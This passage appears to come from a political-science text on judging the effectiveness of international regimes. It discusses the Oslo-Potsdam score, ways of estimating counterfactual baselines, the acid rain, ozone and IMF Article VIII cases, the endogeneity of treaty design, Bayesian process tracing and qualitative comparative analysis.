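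The score merges two standards that the Oslo-Seattle project kept separate, behavioural change and problem-solving, so a regime that changes behaviour a great deal can still score low if the problem needed much more. The score also hides the size of the effect. A regime that cuts emissions from 10 to 7 when the optimum is 4 scores 0.5, the same as the regime in the starting example. The score becomes unstable when a regime had little room to improve on the baseline. With a baseline of 100 and an optimum of 98, an error of one unit in measured emissions changes the score by 0.5.

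Choosing the optimum is partly a value judgement. Natural scientists can sometimes identify a threshold, such as how much acid a forest can absorb without significant harm. But avoiding all harm may cost more than it is worth. Helm and Sprinz give the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids, which most people would like but which seems far too expensive. They prefer the emission levels that minimise the combined cost of pollution and clean-up across all countries.

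### Six ways to estimate the baseline

Researchers have tried several methods of estimating what would have happened without a regime, and each needs an assumption that can easily be wrong.

| Method | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Specialists know governments well enough to say what they would have done. | Specialists may overrate a regime they have worked on, and others cannot check their reasoning. |
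| Projection of trends | Earlier trends would have continued. | New technology or political upheaval can break a trend. |
| Economic models of self-interest | Each state would have done what suited it best, given what the others did. | A model may have several solutions, or leave out something that states care about. |
| Comparison with non-members | Members would otherwise have behaved like the states that stayed out. | States that join usually differ from those that don't, and the regime may influence both. |
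| Synthetic controls | A weighted mix of non-members that tracked a member before the treaty would have gone on tracking it. | There may be too few suitable non-members. |
| Physical simulation | The model of nature is right, and so are the emissions that researchers feed into it. | It gives no evidence about what governments would have done. |

A synthetic control is a more careful comparison with non-members, because it uses a mix of them that closely matched the member before the treaty. Suppose that for ten years before a treaty, a member's emissions stayed close to the average of two non-members, at about 50. Five years after the treaty, that average is 45 and the member's emissions are 35, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 10. This estimate would be too high if factories had moved from the member to the two non-members, and too low if the treaty had created a market for cleaner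 technology that the non-members then bought. When nearly every country joins, as with the ozone treaty, hardly any non-members remain to build the mix from.

### Acid rain in Europe

Helm and Sprinz calculated scores for the regime, begun in 1979, on air pollution that drifts across European borders. Its members made separate promises about two pollutants that cause acid rain. Those that signed the Helsinki Protocol of 1985 agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Parties to the Sofia Protocol of 1988 agreed to emit no more nitrogen oxides in 1994 than in 1987.

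For sulphur, research teams in ten countries asked senior specialists from government, environmental groups and universities how much their country's government would have reduced emissions if the regime had not existed. An expert with long experience of the regime answered the same question for every country, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers where they differed. For nitrogen oxides, Helm and Sprinz had only the expert's answers.

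They then used these answers to calculate the optimum. A self-interested government should cut emissions until removing one more tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne does at home. Suppose a government would have stopped at $100 a tonne, and only a third of its pollution lands on its own territory. If its neighbours value the damage equally, each tonne does about $300 of damage in total, so under a perfect regime the government would keep cutting until the last tonne cost $300 to remove. Helm and Sprinz's main version also assumes that a tonne does less harm when the air is cleaner, which makes the optimum less strict.

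| Pollutant and assumption about damage | Cut without regime | Actual cut | Optimal cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur, less harm per tonne in cleaner air | 41% | 49% | 62% | 0.39 |
| Sulphur, constant harm per tonne | 41% | 49% | 76% | 0.24 |
| Nitrogen oxides, less harm per tonne in cleaner air | 11% | 14% | 21% | 0.31 |
| Nitrogen oxides, constant harm per tonne | 11% | 14% | 45% | 0.11 |

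(The rounded percentages give slightly different scores.)

European emissions fell by 49 per cent under the sulphur agreement, more than the 30 per cent its signatories had promised. But experts estimated that they would have fallen by 41 per cent without it, so the agreement accounts for only 8 of the 49 percentage points. It made some difference but left most of the possible improvement unachieved.

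The exact scores deserve less trust than that general finding. If the experts had put the sulphur baseline at 45 per cent instead of 41, with the optimum still at 62, the score would have dropped from 0.39 to 0.24. Four points is a small error for people guessing what two dozen governments would have done over thirteen years. Helm and Sprinz also warn that their cost figures for Central and Eastern Europe may be too high. Lower costs would have made the optimum stricter and reduced the scores.

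Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because a regime may also influence countries that don't join. Britain and Spain did not sign the Helsinki Protocol, but the regime seems to have influenced them. Britain cut its sulphur emissions by 35 per cent, against an estimated 29 per cent without the regime, and Spain by 38 per cent, against an estimated 23. A researcher who used these two countries to estimate what would have happened without the regime would have underestimated its effect. Finland cut its emissions by 79 per cent, more than its optimum of 64 per cent. Helm and Sprinz suggest that some environmentally concerned countries could hardly have demanded large cuts from others while doing little themselves.

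### Would countries have saved the ozone layer anyway?

The choice of baseline has divided researchers more sharply over the ozone layer. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, studied how far countries cut their emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that destroy ozone, in the late 1980s. In their theory, states that act purely in their own interest contribute more to a public good as they get richer, so the cuts should rise almost in a straight line with national income, after allowing for differences in what countries want. The cuts followed this pattern. An earlier version, Sandler and Murdoch's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994), concluded that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

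Self-interest explains some of the early action. Sunstein, a legal scholar, notes that for some nations, including the United States, cutting CFCs was worthwhile even if they acted alone. But Murdoch and Sandler's statistical evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, Wagner (2009) found that many of their emission figures were estimates, which showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme. The estimation method also seems to have created a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the reported figures, the straight-line relationship did not hold.

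Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that the disputed data was the only information governments in the 1980s had to respond to. That is a fair point about what each government believed the others were doing, but it applies much less to a government's own cuts, which the study was trying to explain.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, projected a trend instead and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated how CFC production varied with income per head in about 30 countries between 1976 and 1988, before the treaty took effect. Production rose as countries got richer and began to fall only at around $16,000 a head in 1986 prices. Most poor countries were far below that level, so they projected that without the treaty production would have tripled over the next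 fifty years. The projection assumes that poor countries would have followed the path of rich ones even if cheap substitutes had appeared, which may exaggerate the treaty's effect.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew uncontrolled by 3 per cent a year. That world loses 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes. In a later simulation that Eos reported, plants at those latitudes no longer absorb more carbon than they release.

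These figures assume that nobody regulated the chemicals at all, which is worse than having no treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and other governments might have acted later. Growth of 3 per cent a year also multiplies production by 4.4 in fifty years, well above Swanson and Mason's factor of three. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) quotes the 2022 international scientific assessment, which estimates that the treaty avoids 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century but describes its own comparison world as an "extreme scenario".

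Much of this dispute makes little difference to the Oslo-Potsdam score. Suppose production is now 2 per cent of its 1986 level and the optimum is zero. If production would otherwise have tripled, the treaty scores 0.99. If countries acting alone would have halved it, the score is still 0.96. The score falls to 0.5 only if they would have cut production to 4 per cent by themselves. Murdoch and Sandler studied cuts in the late 1980s, before the full phase-out and before China and India had joined. Even if they were right about those years, the treaty probably still deserves a high score, although the amount of ozone it saved is much less certain.

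Young observes that statistical case studies, mostly by economists, tend to cast doubt on whether regimes matter, while political scientists' qualitative studies tend to find that they do. He suspects that the disciplines' attitudes towards institutions partly explain the difference. Swanson and Mason's result is an exception, but the pattern is a good reason to compare several baselines before calling a regime a success or a failure.

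### Can anyone measure it?

Young (2001), in *Inferences and Indices*, reviewed attempts to measure effectiveness and judged their results modest, "though hardly trivial". He doubts that researchers can fix either end of the Oslo-Potsdam scale. A model of self-interest often has several solutions, as when two states could adopt either of two technical standards, and it doesn't show which would have occurred without the regime. It also leaves out population, technology and economic growth, which affect pollution whatever governments decide. Young adds that the model excludes cooperation outside the regime, so it makes the baseline too bleak and overstates the regime's effect.

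In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal concede that the models may have several solutions and leave out important forces, but say that every theory in political science leaves out important forces. They reject the charge that the baseline rules out cooperation, because in some solutions states cooperate without the regime, and because Helm and Sprinz's experts already knew how closely European governments had been working together before the regime existed.

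Young's objections to the optimum are harder to answer. People disagree about what the best outcome is, and a score based on emissions alone misses side effects, fairness and what governments learn from one another. A treaty could score 1 for eliminating a pollutant even if firms switched to a more harmful substitute. Hovi and colleagues reply that researchers can apply the same formula to fairness or other goals, and that a simple measure is easier for critics to check. But with separate scores for emissions and fairness, someone would still have to decide how much each should count.

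Their most useful defence is that a score can be wrong and still show whether a regime is improving. Suppose the true baseline is 90, a researcher believes it is 100, and the optimum is 40. A change in the rules then cuts emissions from 80 to 60.

| | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| True baseline of 90 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mistaken baseline of 100 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Both scores are too high, but the researcher correctly sees an improvement because the error is the same before and after. When researchers compare a fishing regime with an air pollution regime, different experts supply the baselines and may err in opposite directions, so the regime with the higher score may be the less effective one. This is a serious limitation because comparing regimes is one of the main reasons for having a standard score.

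Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, acknowledged the appeal of a common scale but denied that a faulty measure is better than none. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution*, called their own measure "imperfect" but pointed out that most alternatives estimate only whether a regime made a difference, not whether it solved the problem. They had already made the sensible proposal that researchers apply different methods to the same cases and see whether the results agreed. They also suggested reporting the spread of experts' estimates rather than a single figure, which for European sulphur would have shown the uncertainty that 0.39 leaves out.

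### Treaties that never existed and disasters that never came

The formula always gives a score of zero to a regime that never formed, because actual performance then equals the no-regime counterfactual. The score is zero however much or little the states could have gained by agreeing. If emissions are 100, a perfect regime might have cut them to 40, which would make the failure to agree a large missed opportunity, or only to 98, in which case the states lost almost nothing.

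The gap between the baseline and the optimum is therefore more informative here than the score. But the states could probably never have agreed on a perfect regime, so the analyst also has to estimate what they might realistically have signed and then obeyed. Suppose the most likely treaty would have cut emissions from 100 to 85. Emissions were then 15 units higher because the states failed to agree, not the full 60 between the baseline and the optimum. The talks may also have changed behaviour without producing a treaty, for instance by alerting governments to the problem. In that case, even the actual emissions reflect some international cooperation.

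Regimes meant to prevent rare disasters are hard to judge because the outcome usually looks the same whether or not they work. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year without a regime and 0.5 per cent with one. The chance of avoiding one for fifty years is then about 61 per cent without the regime and 78 per cent with it. Someone who at first thought the regime equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should, after fifty years without a nuclear war, put the chance that it works at only about 56 per cent. Even if the regime works, there is a 22 per cent chance of nuclear war within the fifty years, and most people would then call the regime a failure.

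Researchers could at least measure actual sulphur emissions. For the risk of nuclear war, they would have to estimate actual performance too, so all three numbers in the formula would be guesses. They can track more frequent events, such as how many countries start or give up weapons programmes and how often inspectors find undeclared material. The Oslo-Seattle specialists who scored the nuclear regime could judge whether it had changed what states did. But researchers would still have to estimate how much a drop in weapons programmes reduces the chance of war, and they can't check that estimate because there has been no nuclear war between nuclear-armed states.

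## Whether design can be separated from states' incentives

A regime can produce better results than would have occurred without it, even if its design contributed nothing. Its members may have written strict rules because they were already determined to act, and the same determination may have produced the good result. The incentives that shape a regime's results also shape its rules, which political scientists call the endogeneity of design. This is a bigger problem for the view that regimes fail through bad design than for the other explanations, because advice to redesign is useless if states' incentives fully determine the rules they write.

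### Are regimes only a by-product?

Susan Strange's *Cave! hic dragones* (1982) dismissed the study of regimes as a fad that was imprecise, biased towards order and too static. Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) quotes her central claim, that regimes are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or states' view of their interests changes. In Krasner's terms, she treats regimes as epiphenomenal, meaning they are by-products of power and interests with little or no effect of their own.

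Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, took much the same view of institutions meant to keep the peace. He argued that powerful states create them to keep or increase their share of power, and that they have "no independent effect on state behavior". He accepted that NATO had helped to prevent a third world war, but thought this was mainly due to the balance of power between the two Cold War blocs. With the Soviet Union gone, he argued, NATO would have to disappear or be rebuilt to fit the new distribution of power.

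By 2024 NATO had grown from 16 members to 32. Mearsheimer could call that rebuilding, which makes his prediction hard to test. Ruggie (1995) replied that American policymakers after 1945 pursued institutional aims as well as balance-of-power ones, despite objections from realists at home. If so, American power alone did not determine what they built, although their aims are not evidence that the institutions worked.

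The sceptics make one claim about where institutions come from and another about what they do, and one can accept the first without the second. A driver's wish to stop explains both why the brake pedal is pressed and why the car halts, but without brakes the car would have kept going. Similarly, in Krasner's scheme, power and interests shape a regime, which then affects behaviour.

Even so, reformers can do little with a regime of that kind. *Domestic Politics and the Design of International Institutions*, a study of the North American Commission for Environmental Cooperation, argues that states consider how effective a structure is likely to be when they choose it, so institutions matter to the extent that states want them to.

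### How tightly the problem controls the design

Mitchell describes two extremes. With no endogeneity, a regime's design is independent of the problem it addresses. With perfect endogeneity, anyone who knew everything about the problem could predict the design exactly, and the negotiators would have no real choices. He thinks most cases lie between these extremes, with states choosing among real but limited alternatives.

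The usual remedy is to control for problem structure by comparing regimes that face similar problems. This works only if similar problems sometimes produce different designs. If problem structure fully determined design (perfect endogeneity), regimes with the same problem would all have the same design, leaving no differences in design to compare.

Mitchell illustrates the difficulty with the treaty on trade in endangered species, which is harder to enforce than the ozone treaty because many more people could break it. This difference also influenced the enforcement provisions that states adopted and the role they gave companies and campaign groups in monitoring. If one treaty works better, the reason may be its provisions, or it may be that the problem was easier to solve and also led states to choose those provisions.

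### A hundred invented regimes

Suppose there are 100 regimes, 50 for benign problems and 50 for malign ones. States find it easier to agree on strong designs when their interests coincide, so 40 of the benign cases have a strong design but only 10 of the malign cases do. Suppose also that design makes no difference to success, and that 80 per cent of benign cases and 20 per cent of malign cases succeed.

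| | Strong design | Weak design |
|---|---|---|
| Benign problem | 32 of 40 succeed (80%) | 8 of 10 succeed (80%) |
| Malign problem | 2 of 10 succeed (20%) | 8 of 40 succeed (20%) |
| All regimes | 34 of 50 succeed (68%) | 16 of 50 succeed (32%) |

The rows above the bottom one compare problems of equal difficulty, and in them strong and weak designs do equally well. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that a strong design more than doubles the chance of success.

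That check fails when some combinations of design and difficulty have no cases. If all 50 benign cases had strong designs and all 50 malign cases had weak ones, strong designs would succeed 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 20 per cent. The figures would be the same if design caused the whole difference and difficulty had no effect. More cases of the same two kinds wouldn't help, because none would pair a weak design with a benign problem or a strong design with a malign one.

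One empty cell is less serious. If every benign case had a strong design but the malign cases were still split 10 to 40, the researcher could see that design made no difference to malign problems, but could not make the same comparison for benign ones. A regression could still estimate a single effect of design for both kinds of problem, but only by assuming that the effect is the same.

Even if every cell of the table contains cases, errors in judging difficulty can create a false effect of design. Suppose coders mislabel a fifth of the cases in each cell, calling benign problems malign or the reverse. Among the regimes they label benign, strong designs then succeed 76 per cent of the time and weak ones 50 per cent. Among those they label malign, the figures are 50 and 24 per cent. Real malignity scores are rough, so such errors could account for some of the link that Breitmeier and colleagues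 found between deep rules and success.

The error can also make good designs look bad. States may save inspectors and penalties for problems where cheating is most tempting. If 40 of the malign cases had strong designs and only 10 of the benign ones did, strong designs would appear to succeed 32 per cent of the time and weak ones 68 per cent.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe this kind of selection in their argument about treaty depth. States can comply with a shallow treaty without any threat of penalties, because it requires little more than they would have done anyway. The existence of many treaties with good compliance and few penalties therefore doesn't show that a deep treaty could work without penalties.

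### Did signing change anything?

Researchers have debated this problem in unusual detail in the case of Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict current payments abroad, for instance by refusing importers the foreign currency they need. It can't formally withdraw the promise. The IMF doesn't directly reward countries for accepting the article or punish them for staying out, which makes the effect of the promise somewhat easier to isolate.

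In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons still found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments after allowing for economic conditions and other measured influences. She argued that governments signed to reassure markets and then complied to protect their reputation.

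But perhaps countries signed because they had already stopped restricting payments, as von Stein (2005) argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* IMF officials usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and the decline started about four years before they signed.

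Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, predicting whether a country signs, whether signatories restrict payments, and whether non-signatories do. This method allows unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restrictions. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, which suggests that the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments.

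Von Stein estimated the effect of signing by calculating an average non-signatory's chance of restricting payments under each of the last two equations. Signing lowered that chance by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted its restrictions, and made almost no difference after that.

On this account, Article VIII mainly screens countries, because the reforms needed for entry deter governments that wouldn't comply. This still differs from Strange's position, because IMF officials promoted those reforms and chose which governments to encourage, so the institution may have influenced policy even if the legal promise added little.

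Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that intends to comply may still be tempted to restrict payments in a crisis, and its promise may then hold it back. They added that some governments may have lifted restrictions early because they planned to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused those early reforms.

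Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model with and without the correction for hidden influences. The correction reduced the first-year effect only from 13.7 to 9.8 points. Most of the drop from Simmons's original estimate came from other changes, especially a different way of allowing for the time since a country's last restriction. They also found that one variable in the model identified the years after signature, so it predicted signing almost perfectly. A model of this type can't give reliable estimates when it includes such a variable.

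For their own estimate, they paired signatories with non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and seemed about equally likely to sign. The countries in each pair were also similar in openness to foreign capital and in membership of the world trade regime, two rough signs of political will. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 43.

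Pairing can't remove differences that nobody has measured. The IMF also generally didn't let countries sign while they still had restrictions, and in one representative set of pairs, about two-thirds of the signatories had restrictions in the year before they signed. Some of the 24 points may therefore come from this entry requirement rather than from the promise. The requirement is part of the institution's design, so its effect counts as an effect of the institution, but it doesn't show that the promise restrains a government later.

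In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data with a model that allows for hidden influences but makes weaker assumptions about their statistical form. They found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions among signatories by about 6 points on average, and that the effect stayed between 5 and 10 points for a decade. They estimated that the effect would have been 10.5 points for countries that had not signed. They took this difference as evidence of screening, because the non-signatories would have had to change more.

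| Study | Treatment of selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons (2000) | Controls for measured influences | Up to 27 points, fading within about five years |
| Von Stein | Models hidden influences | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Pairs similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models hidden influences with weaker assumptions | About 6 points on average, lasting a decade |

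Braumoeller and colleagues conclude that both sides were partly right. But in their model, the hidden factors that led countries to sign were associated with more restrictions among signatories, the opposite of von Stein's result. Because two careful models differ on the direction of the hidden bias, their exact estimates don't deserve much confidence.

The broad pattern is more reliable. The raw gap was 50 points, and even the highest estimate attributes only about half of it to signing. Every study found some effect, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that commitments are mere by-products. But none of the studies tested design. All signatories accepted the same article, so we can't tell from the data whether different wording would have restrained them more.

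### Designs that incentives did not dictate

To isolate the effect of design, researchers need cases in which something other than states' incentives determined the rules. Mitchell proposes looking for them among regimes that address nearly the same problem. Between 1950 and 2006, states negotiated more than fifty multilateral fisheries agreements, eight of them on high-seas tuna. Two of the eight had not taken effect by 2006, but the other six had many protocols and amendments to compare. The species are related, and similar fleets supply a world market, so the temptation to overfish should be similar.

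States have nevertheless regulated tuna fishing in different ways, with quotas, minimum fish sizes, closed areas or seasons, and limits on fishing effort, some binding and some not. This variety is evidence against perfect endogeneity. But if every agreement has a scientific committee, Mitchell would presume that the problem requires one. Researchers could then compare different kinds of committee but couldn't learn what happens without one.

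The tuna comparison therefore suggests that the choice of rules could be fairly independent of states' incentives, but the basic structure much less so. The comparison could still mislead if members of one agreement were more willing to act than members of another. Mitchell would check for differences in scientific knowledge, fish prices, vessel size, and the number and power of the fishing states. The tanker study is closer to an ideal comparison because both sets of rules covered the same fleet.

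Researchers can also study drafts that negotiators rejected. If a text lost narrowly, or because time ran out, the same states could plausibly have adopted it. The inference is rarely that simple, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 illustrates. More than 170 states have ratified it, but it can't take effect until all 44 states named in the treaty have done so, and several of them have not. Negotiators had considered looser conditions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed only 65 ratifications from any states, took effect in 1997.

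With a clause like that, the test ban would almost certainly be in force among its members. But Britain, China and Russia insisted that the required states include India, Pakistan and Israel, so the looser conditions failed for conflicting with powerful states' interests. Entry into force might not have changed behaviour much either, since only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. Design is probably hardest to separate from incentives in rejected drafts, because states usually have a reason to reject them.

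If Strange is right that a change in power or interests easily upsets a regime, old designs should not survive large changes in either. The UN Security Council still has the permanent members chosen in 1945, although Germany, Japan and India now have larger economies than France. Present economic power can't explain why France has a veto and they do not, but the Charter's amendment rule can, because it lets each permanent member block reform.

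But a rule can survive without having much influence, as when NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation. Researchers therefore have to show that an old rule still changes what states do after the original reasons for it have gone. The Article VIII studies disagree about this. Von Stein found little sign that the promise held once the conditions behind a country's signature had changed, while Braumoeller and colleagues found an effect ten years later. When rules persist, their design can have considerable independent influence, but mainly where the rules are hard to change and states still face consequences for ignoring them.

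International staff are another possible source of independent variation in design, because their goals may differ from those of governments. Tana Johnson argues in *Organizational Progeny* (2014) that officials of existing organisations often help to design new ones and try to protect them from government control. Suppose two new bodies face similar problems, but officials helped to draft only one charter, which gives its secretariat more freedom. Researchers could compare the two bodies to see whether the extra freedom improves results.

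The comparison would be misleading if governments let officials draft the charter because the governments cared little about the problem, since that indifference could also affect the results. It would be more convincing if the officials were involved for an unrelated reason, such as the conference happening to meet where their organisation had its offices. Even then, governments have to approve the charter, so officials are likely to have most influence over provisions that governments overlook or don't mind, such as who appoints the director or prepares the agenda.

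## Whether a failure can be given one cause

A researcher who has separated a regime's design from its members' incentives may find that both contributed to its failure. Most failed regimes have several weaknesses, and several of the six explanations will usually fit part of the record. Young points out that environmental regimes always operate alongside other forces, so even a well-documented weakness may not have caused the failure.

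### When the blame doesn't add up

Sometimes a failure is overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes and each would have been enough alone. The nuclear test ban treaty, for instance, cannot enter into force until all of several missing states ratify it. Each refusal is enough to block it, so if only one of these states ratified, the treaty would still not be in force.

Breitmeier and colleagues see a similar pattern in environmental regimes. A demanding voting rule and a power advantage for laggards can each contribute a great deal to failure, but where one is present the other adds little. A reformer who changed only the voting rule might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the rule didn't matter.

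Other causes do harm only in combination. A consensus rule does no harm until a determined member objects, and that member could do no harm if the others could outvote it. The table shows how much a made-up treaty would cut emissions when it faces different obstacles.

| Obstacles present | Each is enough to block the treaty | They block it only together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 0 | 100 |
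| B only | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both obstacles are present, so the treaty achieves nothing. Removing either A or B alone would gain nothing in the middle column and 100 in the last. If a researcher measures each obstacle's share of the blame by what its removal would achieve, the shares add up to zero in the middle column and 200 per cent in the last. The question of how much of a failure was due to bad design may therefore have no answer, even for someone who knows all the facts.

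Analysts also tend to choose the cause they know how to address. *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2015) lists some of the faults scholars have found in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Barrett, who studies why states join treaties, wrote that the protocol hardly deterred states from staying out. Brian Copeland and Scott Taylor, who study trade, wrote that its design neglected lessons from trade theory. Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner criticised its inflexible top-down structure, which negotiators had borrowed from treaties on other problems.

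All of these may be right, and a negotiator has good reason to look for a cause that someone can change. But the cause that is easiest to change may not be the one that did the most damage. For example, adding a missing clause to an agreement is easier than replacing an energy system, regardless of which contributed more to the failure.

### Clues within a single case

Process tracing tests a causal claim within one case by looking for the evidence that each step of the claimed mechanism should leave. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts these tests by how much passing or failing them supports or weakens an explanation. Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing doesn't confirm it. An explanation that passes a smoking-gun test is strongly confirmed, while one that fails is only somewhat weakened.

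The suspicion that the derivatives industry persuaded the Basel Committee to drop its proposed capital charge can be tested in two ways. The first is a hoop test of whether the industry objected before the committee changed its mind. If it objected only afterwards, it could not have caused the change. An early objection proves little, since lobbies object to many proposals that regulators keep. The second is to look for a smoking gun, such as minutes in which committee members agreed to drop the charge to satisfy the industry. Officials seldom write such things down, so the lack of such minutes would not rule out the industry's influence.

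The two tests differ in how likely the evidence is under each explanation. The chances below are invented, and the last two columns assume that the explanation and its rival seemed equally likely at first.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is right | Chance if the rival is right | Odds if researchers find it | Odds if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | about 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
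| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 | about 0.8 to 1 |

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would replace the named tests with direct use of Bayes' rule, because evidence supports an explanation to some degree and doesn't simply pass or fail it. A researcher states the rival explanations and how likely each seems at the start, then estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. For any two explanations, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities.

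Suppose a state has left a fisheries treaty. It may have left because its quota was too small or because it thought the voting was rigged, and the two explanations seem equally likely. A researcher then discovers that the state turned down a larger quota shortly before it left. If the chance of such a refusal is 60 per cent under the voting explanation and 15 per cent under the quota explanation, the refusal is four times as likely under the voting explanation, so the odds in favour of that explanation rise from even to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. If the researcher had initially thought the quota explanation four times as likely, the same discovery would only have made the odds even.

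A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but only by what it adds to the first. A minister's speech about rigged votes might be twice as likely under the voting explanation, which would raise the odds to 8 to 1. But if the minister gave the speech to justify turning down the quota, it may add almost nothing.

The rival explanation also has to be specific. In an example from Fairfield and Charman, police find a suspect's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Likewise, no one can test a rival as vague as "the regime failed for some other reason".

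Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on historical evidence is partly arbitrary. But when two scholars disagree, they can use the numbers to see whether they started from different odds or read the same document differently.

### Rivals that share a cause

The odds are easy to calculate only if at most one of the explanations can be true. Weak penalties and unfair rules could both have damaged a regime, so a researcher can't simply test one against the other. In a note added in 2019, Collier endorses the idea that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, prefer to reword the explanations so that they do. In their view, a claim that both causes "matter" is too vague to test because it doesn't say how the causes produced the result.

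If many members disobeyed a regime's rules, the main cause might have been weak penalties or unfair rules. Members might also have disobeyed only where both were present, or each might have added something independently. Only one of these explanations can be true, and they imply different behavior. If disobedience required both, members that thought the rules fair should have obeyed them even though nobody would have punished a breach. If weak penalties were enough, those members should have disobeyed too.

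This wording covers causes that work together, and another version ("either would have been enough") covers overdetermination. Bennett and colleagues advise starting with the simplest versions and adding complicated ones only if the evidence requires them, because an explanation with enough parts can be made to fit almost anything.

A researcher can also ask which single change would most plausibly have altered the result. The answer depends on how likely each change was and how much it would have helped. Suppose a new great-power ally would have had a 90 per cent chance of saving a regime, but the chance of recruiting one was only 5 per cent. A larger budget would have had a 40 per cent chance of saving it, and the chance that members would approve one was 50 per cent. The chance of a rescue was then 4.5 per cent through the ally and 20 per cent through the budget, so the budget is the better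 answer, even though an ally would have helped more.

If the failure was overdetermined, no single change would have prevented it. The researcher then has to look for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented it, which may be two changes that nobody at the time thought of combining.

### Combinations across many regimes

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) can reveal such combinations. In the simplest form of QCA, researchers code every condition and the outcome as present or absent in each case. A condition is necessary if every successful case has it, and a combination is sufficient if every case that has it succeeds.

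| Made-up regime | Good knowledge | Strong pushers | Majority voting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |

All three successes have good knowledge, so it is necessary here, but it isn't sufficient, because the fourth regime has it and still fails. It is sufficient when combined with either strong pushers or majority voting. A lack of good knowledge can therefore be enough to make a regime fail, and so can the absence of both strong pushers and majority voting.

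Breitmeier and colleagues applied QCA to both environmental datasets described earlier. Solid knowledge of the problem is part of every route to success in the International Regimes Database, and of all but one in the Oslo-Seattle cases. The exception combined strong pushers with a capable institution.

The routes to failure are more varied, as these examples show.

| Dataset and problems covered | Outcome | Combination that went with it |
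|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle, benign problems | Little behavioural change | Poor knowledge and strong laggards |
| International Regimes Database, all problems | Little contribution to solving the problem | A benign, well-understood problem, a consensus rule and strong laggards |
| International Regimes Database, all problems | Little contribution to solving the problem | A benign, well-understood problem, shallow and non-binding rules, and help with compliance rather than penalties |

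Poor knowledge appears in six of the nine routes to failure in the Oslo-Seattle cases, but in only one of the routes in the larger database. In most of the database's other routes, regimes failed even though states understood the problem well. A lack of good science is therefore a plausible reason for a particular regime's failure, but good science does not guarantee that a regime will succeed.

QCA can make thin evidence look more exact than it is. Breitmeier and colleagues had to split every scale into high and low, so moving a cut-off could change the combinations of conditions they found. They also lowered the minimum number of cases to one for the benign Oslo-Seattle problems, of which there were only twelve. Several of the combinations for failure include laggards having no power advantage, which can hardly have caused the failure and may just be something a few failed regimes had in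 common. Breitmeier and colleagues don't claim that the combinations hold generally, and anyone who wants to treat one as a cause still has to trace how it worked in particular cases.

### Why decline is hard to diagnose

As noted earlier, the model that Breitmeier and colleagues tested on changes within regimes caught many improvements but no declines.

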